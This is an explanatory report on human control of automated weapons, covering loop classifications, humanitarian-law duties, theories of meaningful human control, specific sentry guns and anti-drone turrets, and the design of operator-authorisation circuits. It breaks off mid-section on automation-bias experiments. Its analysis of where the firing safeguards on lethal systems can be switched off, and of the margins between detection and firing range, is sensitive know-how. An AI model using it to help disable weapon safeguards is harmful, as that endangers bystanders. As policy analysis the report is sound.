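# Human control of automated weapons: operator authorisation, warnings and other voluntary safeguards, and what binding rules would add

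## Background: machines that can fire by themselves and the places where a person can decide

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Militaries have had such weapons for decades. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) reports that by 2015 at least 30 countries had automated defences that could shoot down incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft while a person watched. Sentry guns use similar technology on land. They are fixed guns that monitor an area with sensors and can aim by themselves, and some versions can also fire by themselves. Their targets may be people on foot.

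Makers and armies usually add safeguards, such as requiring a person to approve the shot, warning intruders by loudspeaker, or limiting the area the gun covers. There is no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons to require any of these. In November 2026, the parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) gave a group of government experts two more years to develop an instrument but left open whether it will be legally binding, according to the Turkish news outlet Anews. Until such a treaty exists, much depends on where in the firing sequence a person can step in and what that person can know and do at that point.

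### One engagement, from detection to firing

The example here is a sentry gun on a border fence. The stages below are a somewhat simplified version of the functions that the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), lists for weapons of this kind.

| Stage | What the machine does | What a person can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Before activation | Nothing yet | Which sensor pattern counts as a target (the target profile), which area and hours the gun covers, whether to switch it on |
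| Detection and tracking | Picks up a moving shape and follows it | Whether to look more closely or send a patrol |
| Identification | Compares the shape with the target profile | Whether the match is right |
| Cueing and ranking | Alerts the operator and puts several shapes in order | Which one to examine first |
| Selection | Marks one shape for attack, if its settings allow | Whether to attack this one at all |
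| Firing | Aims and times the shot | Whether to approve it, or to override it |
| After the first shot | Continues, stops or moves to the next shape | Whether to cease fire |

The official definitions depend on who selects the targets. The Pentagon classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator keeps control over which targets it engages, even if the machine tracks, identifies and ranks potential targets, chooses when to fire and steers the munition. But an operator who comes in at selection is relying on the earlier stages, in which software has already picked the shape on the screen out of the scene and matched it to a profile.

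Different people make these decisions under very different conditions. Horowitz and Scharre describe a commander who sends a squad into a building. One officer has set the rules of engagement, another has authorised the mission, and each soldier decides whether to shoot. All of them make real decisions, but the officers may have time to deliberate, while the soldiers have perhaps a fraction of a second. The problem is more acute with a sentry gun. Before it is activated, there is plenty of time to decide, but nobody knows who will walk up to the fence. By the time anyone knows about the particular person, there may be only seconds left to decide.

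### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on these weapons usually sort them by the human's place in this sequence, which they call the loop. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only after a person approves that engagement, meaning one use of force against one target. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can stop the weapon, but it can fire by itself if that person freezes or looks away. With a human out of the loop, the weapon fires by itself and nobody can stop a particular engagement.

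The Pentagon has three classes of its own. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects its own targets but is designed to let the operator intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. An autonomous weapon needs no further intervention after activation. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones, which leaves "out of the loop" for unsupervised autonomous weapons.

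The Pentagon counts operator-supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon because they too choose targets without human help. Under its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, a single approval can cover an attack on a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not on every tank of a given model. One approval can therefore cover several engagements. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier and that has since scattered. The definition does not make clear whether the swarm may now hunt the tanks one by one.

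One gun can belong to all three classes. Suppose its software can carry out the whole sequence. If a setting blocks every shot until the operator presses a button, the gun is semi-autonomous. Change the setting so that the gun fires unless the operator presses stop, and it becomes operator-supervised. Then send the operator home, or cut the link to the console, and the human is out of the loop with no change to the gun at all. (On paper it might keep the operator-supervised label, because the Pentagon's definition depends on what the designers provided for and not on whether anyone is in the chair.)

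The Altius drones made by Anduril, an American defence company, are in roughly this position. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", and according to Just Security they can run a whole mission alone. But the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final decision on each target, which puts the human in the loop. In its approval process, the Pentagon treats a weapon with both kinds of mode as autonomous.

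Outsiders often cannot tell which mode was in use. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya that attacked convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, which their maker, STM, disputes. It is also unclear when such weapons first arrived. Human Rights Watch (2012) cited predictions that fully autonomous weapons could be 20 to 30 years away. Just Security points out that Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that finds and destroys radar emitters, arguably already met the Pentagon's definition.

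### What the law of armed conflict already asks

In an armed conflict, international humanitarian law (IHL) binds the people who use a weapon, whatever setting the weapon is on. Three of its duties come up repeatedly in this debate.

Distinction means that attackers must tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian property, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An attack that nobody has aimed at a specific military objective is indiscriminate and therefore unlawful.

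Proportionality requires attackers to hold back when the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage they anticipate. No formula determines when harm becomes excessive, so somebody has to judge it.

The duty to take precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means that spare civilians, and cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the harm to civilians looks excessive.

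Whether a machine could carry out these duties is disputed. Article 36 (2016), a British group that campaigns for controls on weapons, argues that the question is badly put because machines do not apply law. In its view, a weapon that fires at the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle is running a process, and the legal judgment belongs to the commander who foresaw what that process would do. The British defence ministry disagreed in a 2011 doctrine note, which Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) quotes and criticises. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, and that this would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed the IHL principles. The two sides disagree about whether the law requires a human judgment on each attack or only a lawful result.

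Even Article 36's reading depends heavily on what counts as an "attack". One attack may include several targets, and the group worries that greater autonomy will stretch the concept to cover ever larger areas and longer periods. If a sentry gun is left on for a month, the attack could be each burst of fire or the whole month. If it is the whole month, one judgment on the first day would cover everyone who later came into range, which seems hard to reconcile with a duty to verify targets.

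### Who sets a limit, and who can lift it

Existing international humanitarian law does not explicitly require a gun to have an approve button or a person to watch it. Such safeguards come from other sources, and some are easier to remove than others.

A voluntary safeguard is one that a maker, a buyer or a defence ministry adopts and can drop without breaking a law. If the safeguard is a software setting, the buyer may be able to change what the maker chose. The Pentagon's directive is also a voluntary safeguard, despite its official tone. The department wrote it, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review it requires in cases of urgent military need, and in 2026 the White House ordered the department to review and update it.

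A binding rule comes from a treaty or a statute, and breaking it is unlawful. A legislature can repeal a statute and a state can leave a treaty on the treaty's terms, but a company or a field commander can do neither. Such rules are hard to make. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus, so even one of its 128 parties can block what the rest want.

Export controls are rules that a government imposes on sales abroad. They legally bind the exporter but constrain the foreign buyer mainly through the conditions attached to a sale. The government that imposed them can relax them or license an exception, and they do not apply to guns that a country builds for itself.

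### Meaningful human control

Having a person in the loop does not guarantee that they do more than an automatic switch would. Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) gives the example of someone who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information.

Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in its April 2013 critique of British policy. It asked for adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects; a positive action by a human to start the attack; and accountability for the result. By 2016 it had added that the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent to its users. It had also added demands on timing, including some capacity to intervene when a weapon operates for long periods. As a rule of thumb, it said that in environments of equal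 complexity, a larger area or a longer period of independent operation means less control, because people come and go and the commander's aims may change.

Horowitz and Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, started from how soldiers use weapons now. They rejected a 2014 proposal by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control that commanders must have "full contextual and situational awareness" and a means of rapidly aborting an attack. They observed that nobody can recall a stone from a sling, and that a fighter pilot who fires beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers for information about the target. They still considered that pilot in control, because the pilot weighs the sensor data together with other knowledge of the weapon and the situation. Their own test requires that people make informed, conscious decisions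 about using the weapon, that they have enough information to ensure their actions are lawful, and that proper design, testing and training make the weapon controllable. They left open whether this control must be exercised over each attack or can be exercised at a higher level, and whether it adds anything to international humanitarian law or only restates it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft, give the most developed theory of meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They draw on work on free will in which a person controls an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own, and they turn this into two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

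The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Whether a system meets this requirement depends on what it would do if the facts were different. They cite an image classifier that was very successful at telling wolves from huskies, but did so by detecting snow in the background. A sentry gun that fires at upright, warm shapes could fail in the same way. It would make no mistakes while only enemy soldiers approached, but it would also shoot a farmer who approached.

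The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Nobody satisfies this condition if the programmers know the weapon's limits but think only the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do. This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith.

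On this theory, decisions made well before the moment of firing could count as control, though Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders at present understand such weapons well enough. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, instead treat the interaction between operator and machine at the point of use as decisive. In their view, the operator must understand both how the system picks targets and the situation, and be able to scrutinise the machine's choice instead of over-trusting it. The disagreement matters for any gun whose main safeguard is a limit that somebody set before switching it on.

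### Is the phrase too vague to use?

Many specialists think the concept of "meaningful human control" is poorly defined. *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (Ekelhof, 2019) says that nobody knows what it means in practice, and *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini) concedes that even its supporters have not settled its content. A critic in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) calls the word "meaningful" the weak point of the whole debate. The US government also objects to the word "control". It argues that focusing on control would obscure the genuine challenges, in a passage quoted in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025). Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, goes further and argues that militaries can permissibly use some weapons that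 nobody oversees while they operate.

Article 36 replied in 2016 that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as open as "meaningful", and that the adjective only marks where a definition is needed. This is fair, since the Pentagon's preferred phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no agreed definition either. But the objection still seems right about a treaty that left "meaningful human control" undefined, because a government could then say that any button for a person to press was enough. The objection is weaker against the components of that control, because accounts of them overlap a good deal. The components give five questions to ask of any safeguard, though they don't set how good an answer has to be.

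1. Does the person have the information? Horowitz and Scharre's standard is enough knowledge of the target, the weapon and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful.
2. Does the person have the time? A judgment that IHL requires cannot happen in an interval too short for thought, and information about a place goes stale while the weapon stays on.
3. Does the person have the understanding? This covers how the weapon picks its targets and where it is known to go wrong, which a clear picture on a screen does not supply.
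4. Does the person have the authority to refuse? The accounts imply this more than they state it, but a duty to cancel an unlawful attack is empty for an operator whose superiors expect every prompt to end in a shot.
5. Does someone answer for errors? Naming a culprit afterwards is not enough on the Delft account: that person must have understood the weapon, and known that the responsibility was theirs, before it fired.

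## Sentry guns: how they work and which safeguards their makers built in

Sentry guns meant for use against people are rare. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems*, a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists only three models: the SGR-A1 and the Super aEgis II from South Korea, and the Sentry Tech from Israel. Both countries wanted them to guard borders. Some newer guns of the same general kind, such as the American Bullfrog, shoot at drones. In all four models, software finds the target, but they differ in what has to happen before the gun fires. Published accounts of that step conflict for the SGR-A1 and the Bullfrog.

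### From the sensor to the shot

A sentry gun usually monitors its area with a digital camera and an infrared camera, which picks up body heat. The SGR-A1 has three low-light cameras plus heat and motion detectors. Velez-Green (2015), in *The South Korean Sentry*, puts the SGR-A1's detection range at two miles (3.2 km) by day and one mile by night. The Super aEgis II can reportedly detect a human-sized target at 3 km in daylight and 2.2 km in the dark.

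Software then looks for patterns of heat and movement that suggest a person. According to SIPRI, none of the three guns can distinguish a civilian from a soldier at this point. However, the SGR-A1 can reportedly recognise arms raised in surrender, and the Super aEgis II can sense explosives under outer clothing. DoDAAM, the South Korean company that makes the Super aEgis II, was also working on software to distinguish friend from foe by uniform. None of these features would identify a farmer or a refugee. Velez-Green writes that Samsung's engineers dealt with the problem by programming the SGR-A1 to treat any human in the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), the strip between the two Koreas, as an enemy.

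Once the software has a target, the mount has to keep the gun on it. The turret of the Super aEgis II turns at 60 degrees a second, so it can face the opposite way in three seconds. A laser measures the distance so that the gun can allow for the bullet's drop and travel time. If a bullet takes one second to reach someone running sideways at 5 metres a second, the gun has to point 5 metres ahead of them. Ordinary remote-controlled guns make the same correction. The Norwegian manufacturer Kongsberg (2026) lists target tracking, stabilisation and automatic lead correction among the features of CROWS, a gun mount used on US Army vehicles, though a soldier still chooses its targets.

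In the last step, the operator fires the gun from a control room or bunker, over a wired network according to Army Guide's *Super aEgis II Robot*. Because the trigger already responds to an electronic command, having software send that command instead of a person should take little or no new hardware, unless the maker has put a physical lock in the firing circuit.

The time an operator has to decide depends partly on how much farther the gun can detect a person than it can shoot. The SGR-A1 carries a light machine gun with a range of about 800 metres. Someone detected at the full daytime range and walking towards it at 5 km/h would take almost half an hour to come within firing range, or about ten minutes at night. The Super aEgis II can carry a 12.7 mm machine gun, which the military news site StrategyPage (2020) says can hit an individual 2 km away with its first burst. At night that leaves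 only 200 metres between detection and firing range, which the same person would walk in under two and a half minutes. The operator can keep watching after that, but the gun can already fire. Fog or broken ground could eliminate the margin for either gun.

| System | Intended target | Range | Firing modes | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGR-A1 | People | Detects at 3.2 km by day, 1.6 km by night; fires to 800 m | Human in the loop, according to its maker; some reports add a mode with a human on the loop | Trials in Iraq and Afghanistan; accounts of use in the DMZ conflict; out of service by 2017 |
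| Super aEgis II | People | Detects at 3 km by day, 2.2 km by night; fires to about 2 km | Human in, on or out of the loop | Guards air bases and infrastructure in Qatar and the UAE; accounts of use in the DMZ conflict |
| Sentry Tech | People | Each tower covers roughly 3 km of boundary | Human in the loop | Gaza boundary |
| Bullfrog | Drones, though it can also target people | Fires to 800 m | Human in the loop, according to its maker; one report has a human on the loop | US Army and Navy |

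### The SGR-A1 and the dispute over automatic fire

Samsung Techwin built the SGR-A1 to take over guard duty from soldiers. South Korea's birth rate was falling, and The Register (2007) judged that a machine that could identify real intruders would save the conscript army many hours of sentry work. It reported that the gun alerts human overseers, who decide how to respond. Human Rights Watch also described a robot that fires if a human gives the command. Each gun reportedly needs at least two people, an operator and a commander.

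Velez-Green believes that the SGR-A1 can also run with a human on the loop, meaning that it shoots by itself unless somebody stops it. He cites a university report for the US Office of Naval Research, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and several news outlets. He also cites Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team and said in 2007 that the final decision to shoot "should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green takes the word "should" to imply that the robot could make the decision.

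Samsung Techwin denies that its robots have an automatic mode. In 2007 Popular Science reported that the company insisted a person must engage a key before pressing the fire button. A spokesman, Huh Kwang-hak, said in 2010 that the robots "cannot automatically fire" at what they detect. Velez-Green replies that neither Samsung nor South Korea could admit to an automatic mode even if one existed, because both had already received bad press over killer robots on the border.

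The evidence on both sides is thin. Yoo's remark fits a gun without an automatic mode just as well, since an engineer might say the same thing to explain why the team left it out. Many reports describe an automatic mode, but some may repeat others, and Velez-Green cites no occasion on which the gun fired on its own. The denials come from a company with an obvious reason to make them. Two years after Velez-Green, SIPRI cautiously sided with the company, writing that the gun can reportedly only alert an operator. A software update might remove the safeguard if the key only unlocks a function on the console, but it can't if the key physically breaks the firing circuit.

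An army might want to drop operator authorisation if attackers could overwhelm the people approving shots. Velez-Green argues that this could happen along a 250 km line, where each operator would be watching several guns and attackers could come in waves or at several points. He thinks guns that fired without waiting for approval would be a stronger deterrent. He accepts that an operator probably couldn't save the first people such a gun shot by mistake, only those who came after them. He would therefore confine these guns to places that civilians cannot enter, and he rules out the US-Mexico border, where most people who cross are no military threat.

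Sources disagree even about where the SGR-A1 was used. According to Velez-Green, it was reportedly tested in the DMZ in 2010, and several units were operating by 2015. SIPRI states that neither Korean gun was ever in the zone, because the 1953 armistice bans weapons there, and that the army used the SGR-A1 only in trial deployments abroad. The ban is weak evidence for this, because both Koreas keep guns at their guard posts in the zone, as Yang's *Three Unresolved Questions About the GP Shooting* shows in its account of an exchange of fire there in May 2020.

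### The Super aEgis II and the safeguards its customers asked for

DoDAAM finished developing the Super aEgis II in 2010. It is a heavier weapon than the SGR-A1, weighing 120 kg without a gun, and it can carry a 12.7 mm machine gun, a 40 mm grenade launcher or portable anti-aircraft missiles. DoDAAM originally designed it to work without an operator. It could detect a person, question and warn them through a speech interface, and open fire.

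SIPRI, citing a 2015 BBC article by Simon Parkin, reports that prospective users of DoDAAM's sentry gun worried that it might make mistakes and asked for safeguards. DoDAAM revised the system to offer three modes, with a human in, on or out of the loop. In the first mode, the operator must enter a password to unlock the firing function and then give a manual command to shoot. According to DoDAAM, every customer at the time had set the gun to this mode.

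This is probably the best example of customer demand leading to a voluntary safeguard on a sentry gun. The buyers wanted a person to approve the shot, and the maker changed the gun to require it. SIPRI mentions no law or government order behind the change. The buyers may have wanted it partly to protect their own staff, who are the people most likely to walk in front of a gun at an air base.

The password keeps unauthorised people from firing the gun and makes an accidental shot less likely, but somebody who knows it can still shoot the wrong person. The operator exercises judgement when giving the manual command. Both safeguards apply only in the first mode, which DoDAAM added while keeping two others that don't require approval.

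StrategyPage wrote in 2020 that DoDAAM can modify most of the Super aEgis II's safety features at a customer's request, so that the gun detects people automatically and software controls the firing. The article names no source for this, and some of its other claims are doubtful. It dates the gun's introduction to 2015, although StrategyPage (2011) had already described it, with human operators controlling whether it could fire. It also identifies the Super aEgis II as the remote-controlled gun that failed in May 2020, when North Korean bullets hit a South Korean guard post and the soldiers there tried to shoot back. Yang doesn't name the maker of that gun. StrategyPage guessed that the gun's sensors may have found nobody to shoot at, but Yang reports that part of the weapon burst and that three attempts to fire it failed.

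The claim about the safeguards is still probably right in substance. If SIPRI's description of the three modes is correct, the gun can already fire without the password or the command, without anyone removing any safeguards. Army Guide's listing for the gun also includes "Manual/Autonomous Firing with Safety" among its features. It is less clear who can switch the mode. StrategyPage suggests that the maker does it on request, in which case DoDAAM could refuse, or its government could tell it to refuse. According to SIPRI, users configure the mode themselves, so an officer at the site might be able to switch it, and the safeguard would last only as long as that officer's superiors wanted it to.

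There is no confirmed case of a Super aEgis II shooting anyone in automatic mode. StrategyPage says it is unclear whether this has ever happened, and mentions a few incidents in which people entered zones guarded by exported guns. DoDAAM has said that all its customers keep a human in the loop, but this claim comes only from the company and is more than ten years old. It also doesn't show how a buyer would set the gun during an attack.

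### Sentry Tech on the Gaza boundary

Israel's armed forces have used the Sentry Tech, made by the Israeli company Rafael, to guard the boundary with Gaza since about 2007. According to StrategyPage (2010), covering the whole boundary would take 16 or 17 gun towers, with some overlap. The boundary is between 50 and 60 km long, so each tower would watch a little over 3 km of it.

SIPRI describes no automatic firing mode for the Sentry Tech. When the sensors pick up a person, the system alerts an operator, who takes control of the weapon. The operator looks through its cameras, can speak to the person and warn them through its audio equipment, and decides whether to fire depending on how the person reacts. The Sentry Tech is therefore more or less a remote-controlled gun that detects people automatically. SIPRI took a similar view of all three guns as armies were then using them, and suggested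 "weaponized autonomous surveillance systems" as a more accurate name.

The human decision matters more here than it would in the DMZ. Palestinian civilians have long lived and farmed near the boundary, so nobody could reasonably assume that every warm, moving shape is a combatant. The operator's decision also appears to be part of the Sentry Tech's design, whereas on the Super aEgis II it is one of three settings. A commander should therefore find it harder to remove, although Rafael could presumably write new software if the army asked.

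The design alone doesn't show whether the approval step protects anyone, because it allows an operator to spend several minutes finding out who somebody is or to fire soon after the alert. Figures for how many people operators have shot and how long they took to approve a shot would be more informative, but SIPRI's entry on the gun gives neither.

### The Bullfrog, a gun for shooting down drones

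Cheap attack drones have created a new market for guns that aim themselves. The Bullfrog, from the American start-up Allen Control Systems, is a turret fitted with an existing machine gun. It uses computer vision to identify and aim at an enemy drone, so that a human can press a button to shoot it down (Mathews, 2025, *Gun turret startup Allen Control Systems raises $30 million Series A round*). The version with the M240, a standard 7.62 mm machine gun, fires 850 rounds a minute and has a maximum effective range of 800 metres, according to Roaten, in *US Marine Corps awards contract for L-MADIS autonomous weapon*. The maker says the turret points to within one sixtieth of a degree. At 800 metres, that allows an error of up to about 23 cm, not counting the natural spread of the bullets.

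An operator has far less time to respond to a drone than to a person on foot. A drone flying at 180 km/h would cross the Bullfrog's whole range in 16 seconds. By the time the operator has reason to press the button, the software has already done nearly all the other steps.

Published descriptions differ on whether an operator must always press the button. Allen Control Systems told Mathews that a UN resolution on autonomous weapons would not affect the company, because only the aiming is automatic and humans remain in full control. The Defense Post lists autonomous and semi-autonomous modes but says that firing requires human authorisation. Sengupta, in *Allen Control Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea, UAE*, calls the system fully autonomous with a human "on the loop", which usually means that it can fire without approval. This may be loose wording, as may have been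 the case in Anduril's marketing of the Altius, or it may describe something the gun can do but the company doesn't allow.

A July 2026 statement from Allen Control Systems makes the second reading more plausible. TechSpot had pointed out that the company's footage showed the Bullfrog switching from flying objects to targets on the ground. The company responded that the gun can identify and target people but cannot engage them without human oversight, because it has "robust software protections against the fully autonomous engagement of designated targets". If software prevents the gun from firing automatically, the rest of the machine is probably capable of doing so, and the safeguard is under the control of whoever controls the software. In the remarks TechSpot quotes, the company did not say whether a buyer could turn the protections off.

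The performance figures measure how well the gun finds and hits drones more than how safe it is for people nearby. NextGen Defense cites a false-negative rate below 2%, which means that the detector misses fewer than two drones in every hundred. The false-positive rate, or how often the software marks something that is not a hostile drone, matters more to people nearby, and it can be high even when the false-negative rate is low. After an Army exercise, the company reported that the gun had hit all seven drones within range and that more than 40 soldiers had qualified on it in under 30 minutes, according to Defense and Munitions. C-UAS Hub adds that the company planned to improve target-switching, durability and performance in low light. Half an hour may well be enough to learn the controls, but it seems very short for learning when to distrust the software, which Bode and Watts want operators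 to understand.

Still, the American armed forces are buying the Bullfrog. Allen Control Systems announced in July 2026 that the Marine Corps would add it to a vehicle-mounted anti-drone system, and said that the Army and Navy had already deployed it. TechSpot values the initial Marine Corps contract at $6.2 million. Roaten's *US Army to test C-UAS auto turret for combat vehicles* reports that the Army also scheduled a large live test on combat vehicles for October 2026. UNN's *American engineers integrated the autonomous Bullfrog turret onto the Ukrainian Magura V7* describes a version on an uncrewed boat that can attack surface targets as well as drones, again with an operator giving the final command.

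### Automated turrets in Ukraine

Ukraine already uses automated turrets in combat, and reports from 2026 describe them shooting at drones. In May the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that more than ten military units had a turret that finds and tracks a drone and calculates its path. The operator then only has to press a button to confirm the kill, he said. Interfax-Ukraine's *AI turret for drone interception deployed on front lines* (2026) reports that the turret also works against drones steered through a fibre-optic cable, which electronic jamming cannot stop. Another Ukrainian gun with AI tracking, the Khyzhak, is mounted on a helicopter that hunts Russia's Shahed attack drones, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Puts AI-Guided Machine-Gun Turret on Helicopter to Hunt Russian Shaheds*.

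By October, 12 turrets were guarding Kyiv against Russia's faster, jet-powered drones, and had shot some down. They have a range of just over a kilometre and need a suitable angle of attack. The New Voice of Ukraine's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) quotes an air force reserve officer as saying that the turrets catch the drones on their final approach. In CNA's *Ukraine says using AI robot guns to shoot down new Russian drones*, the air force spokesman, Yuri Ignat, said that the turrets use cameras and artificial intelligence "to eliminate the human factor".

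Ignat may have meant that nobody approves the shots, or only that software finds targets and operates the gun in place of a gunner. Automatic firing would hardly be surprising, because a drone flying at 500 km/h crosses a kilometre in about seven seconds, and an operator could take two or three of those to check the screen and press a button.

The case for letting a gun fire by itself is much stronger when it defends a city against drones than when it guards a border fence. A jet-powered drone diving on Kyiv in wartime is very unlikely to be harmless, it carries nobody, and waiting could get people in the city killed. The main remaining danger is to aircraft that the software mistakes for drones and to people under the falling bullets and wreckage. But a machine gun that can hit a drone can also hit a person, and the Bullfrog's maker acknowledges that the gun's software can already detect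 people.

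## Operator authorisation: what approving each shot achieves

Makers of sentry guns usually respond to worries about shooting the wrong person by pointing to the operator who has to approve each shot. Engineers can build a gun that cannot fire without approval, but it is much harder to make sure that the operator will notice when the machine is wrong.

### How an approval reaches the gun

A US patent, *System and method for authorizing and executing safe semi-autonomous engagement* (2024), describes one such design in detail. Its gun can sit on an unmanned vehicle while the operator works by radio from somewhere else, but the same arrangement would suit a tower on a border fence. The gun fires only if its fire-control computer receives three signals:

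- An enable signal hands the gun over from manual control to the targeting software.
- An arming signal starts at a physical switch on the operator's panel. It runs through dedicated hardware at both ends of the link, and the panel shows the actual state of the gun's arming circuit.
- A trigger signal comes from the targeting software, once the operator has approved and the software still has its target.

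Because the targeting software can't produce the arming signal, it can't fire the gun by itself, however badly it malfunctions. A lock of this kind is harder to remove than a software setting such as the password mode on the Super aEgis II, because somebody would have to rewire the gun. (A patent only shows a design, though, and doesn't prove that any army uses it.)

Before an engagement, the operator loads the rules for the area, such as what to detect and when to fire, and sends the enable signal. The software then scans its sector. When its image-recognition network detects a possible threat with confidence above a preset level, the software locks on and prompts the operator for approval. The operator's screen may show still images, the software's classification of the threat, and a map with the target, the gun and friendly forces. If the operator agrees, they choose a weapon and arm it.

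Before it sends the trigger signal, the software checks that it kept its lock on the target while waiting for the operator's approval, that the approval arrived in time, and that the rest of the system stayed stable. Without these checks, the weapon could shoot at somebody who had just walked in front of the approved target.

The system also constantly tests the channels between the operator and the gun. If one fails, its signal is lost and the gun enters a safe state in which it cannot fire. With a gun that fires unless the operator presses stop, a dead link would instead remove the only safeguard. But an attacker can stop the patent's gun from firing by jamming the radio, which gives armies a reason to want an automatic mode in reserve.

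The arming circuit proves only that somebody closed a switch. Only the software checks tie the switch to one particular target, so a change to the software could probably let one approval cover several people. Approvals travel over a reliable radio channel with little capacity, while live monitoring and manual control use a second channel with much more. If the second channel failed, the operator could apparently still approve a shot based on a few still images from the machine.

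According to the patent, a fault in the operator's panel could cause an accidental shot only if three other units failed in the same short interval. This protects well against equipment faults, but it doesn't stop an operator from approving a shot at the wrong person.

### The operator as a second detector

An operator who approves shots does the same job as the software, which is to sort dangerous people from harmless ones. But the operator only gets to judge the people whom the software has already flagged. The number of harmless people whom the operator approves for attack is therefore a product of three numbers:

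wrongful approvals = harmless detections × the machine's false-alarm rate × the chance that the operator approves a false alert

In an invented example, a gun detects 1,000 people near a fence, of whom 5 are hostile. The software flags 95% of the hostile people and 2% of the rest, so it raises about 5 correct alerts and about 20 false ones. Only about 19% of the alerts concern a hostile person, even though the software classifies 98% of the people correctly. The table shows what happens next, assuming that the operator approves every correct alert and that every shot hits.

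| Who approves | Harmless people shot | Hostile people shot | Share of shots that hit a harmless person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the gun fires at every alert | about 20 | about 5 | 81% |
| An operator who rejects half of the false alerts | about 10 | about 5 | 68% |
| An operator who rejects 90% of the false alerts | about 2 | about 5 | 30% |

The careful operator spares 18 of the 20 harmless people, which is a strong reason to have one. Even so, 30% of the approved shots hit the wrong person. If 1,000 people passed the gun every week, it would shoot about 100 harmless people a year. To know the danger to bystanders, a buyer would need the gun's false-alarm rate and a measured rate at which its operators approve false alerts.

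Most of the alerts are false because hostile people are so rare. If the same gun faced an attack in which 500 of the 1,000 people were hostile, it would raise 475 correct alerts and 10 false ones, so 98% of its alerts would be right. An operator who got used to approving shots during that attack might keep approving them on a quiet night, when four out of five alerts are false. An operator may also dismiss a real alert after weeks of false ones.

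Whoever sets the software's confidence threshold can change the operator's task without changing the approval step. Sylvia (2025), writing about Israel's use of AI in Gaza, notes that a high threshold for identifying a target reduces the risk of killing civilians by mistake, if the system is accurate, while a low one can make a campaign effectively indiscriminate. In the example, a lower threshold that doubled the false-alarm rate to 4% would produce about 40 false alerts. The operator would then have more alerts to review and would have to reject 95% of the false ones, instead of 90%, to keep wrongful approvals at two.

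### Why the operator and the machine make the same mistakes

An army that tests its operators on randomly selected images may underestimate how often they will approve a false alert. The false alerts they see at work are images that have already fooled the software, and those tend to be difficult for people too.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tenth of the 1,000 detections happen in fog, but fog causes 15 of the 20 false alerts. The operator wrongly approves 10% of harmless images in clear weather and 60% in fog. Testing the operator on random images would give an average error rate of 15%, which implies three wrongful approvals among the 20 false alerts. The actual average would be 9.5, with 9 of those in fog.

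This problem is worse when the operator sees only the gun's own camera pictures, because they then have no evidence that the software lacked. At a kilometre in the dark, the operator and the software may both misidentify a hoe as a rifle. In the patent's design, the approval request also includes the threat type identified by the software, so the operator may read that classification before forming their own view.

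A better camera would help with only some of these errors. None of the sentry guns in SIPRI's survey could tell a civilian from a soldier, and a sharper picture of a person in ordinary clothes doesn't show which they are either. An operator who knows that farmers harvest beside the fence at dawn has information that the software lacks. Outside knowledge of this sort kept the fighter pilot in control in Horowitz and Scharre's example. An operator in a distant bunker, with six guns to watch and no contact with the people who patrol the fence, may have no such knowledge to add to the camera picture.

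### Experiments on automation bias

An operator with good evidence may still not use it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. In a review of military software, Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a milder version, in which people stop scrutinising the software's output, and a more severe one, in which they keep relying on it after seeing contradictory information. Even the milder version is a serious problem for a sentry gun, because an operator who never looks at the picture provides no check on the machine.

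*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults on a simple military task, with 1,000 from each of nine countries, including China, Russia, South Korea and the United States. After five practice rounds, each participant saw ten pictures of partly or completely obscured aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from a "team member", which was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The suggestion was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

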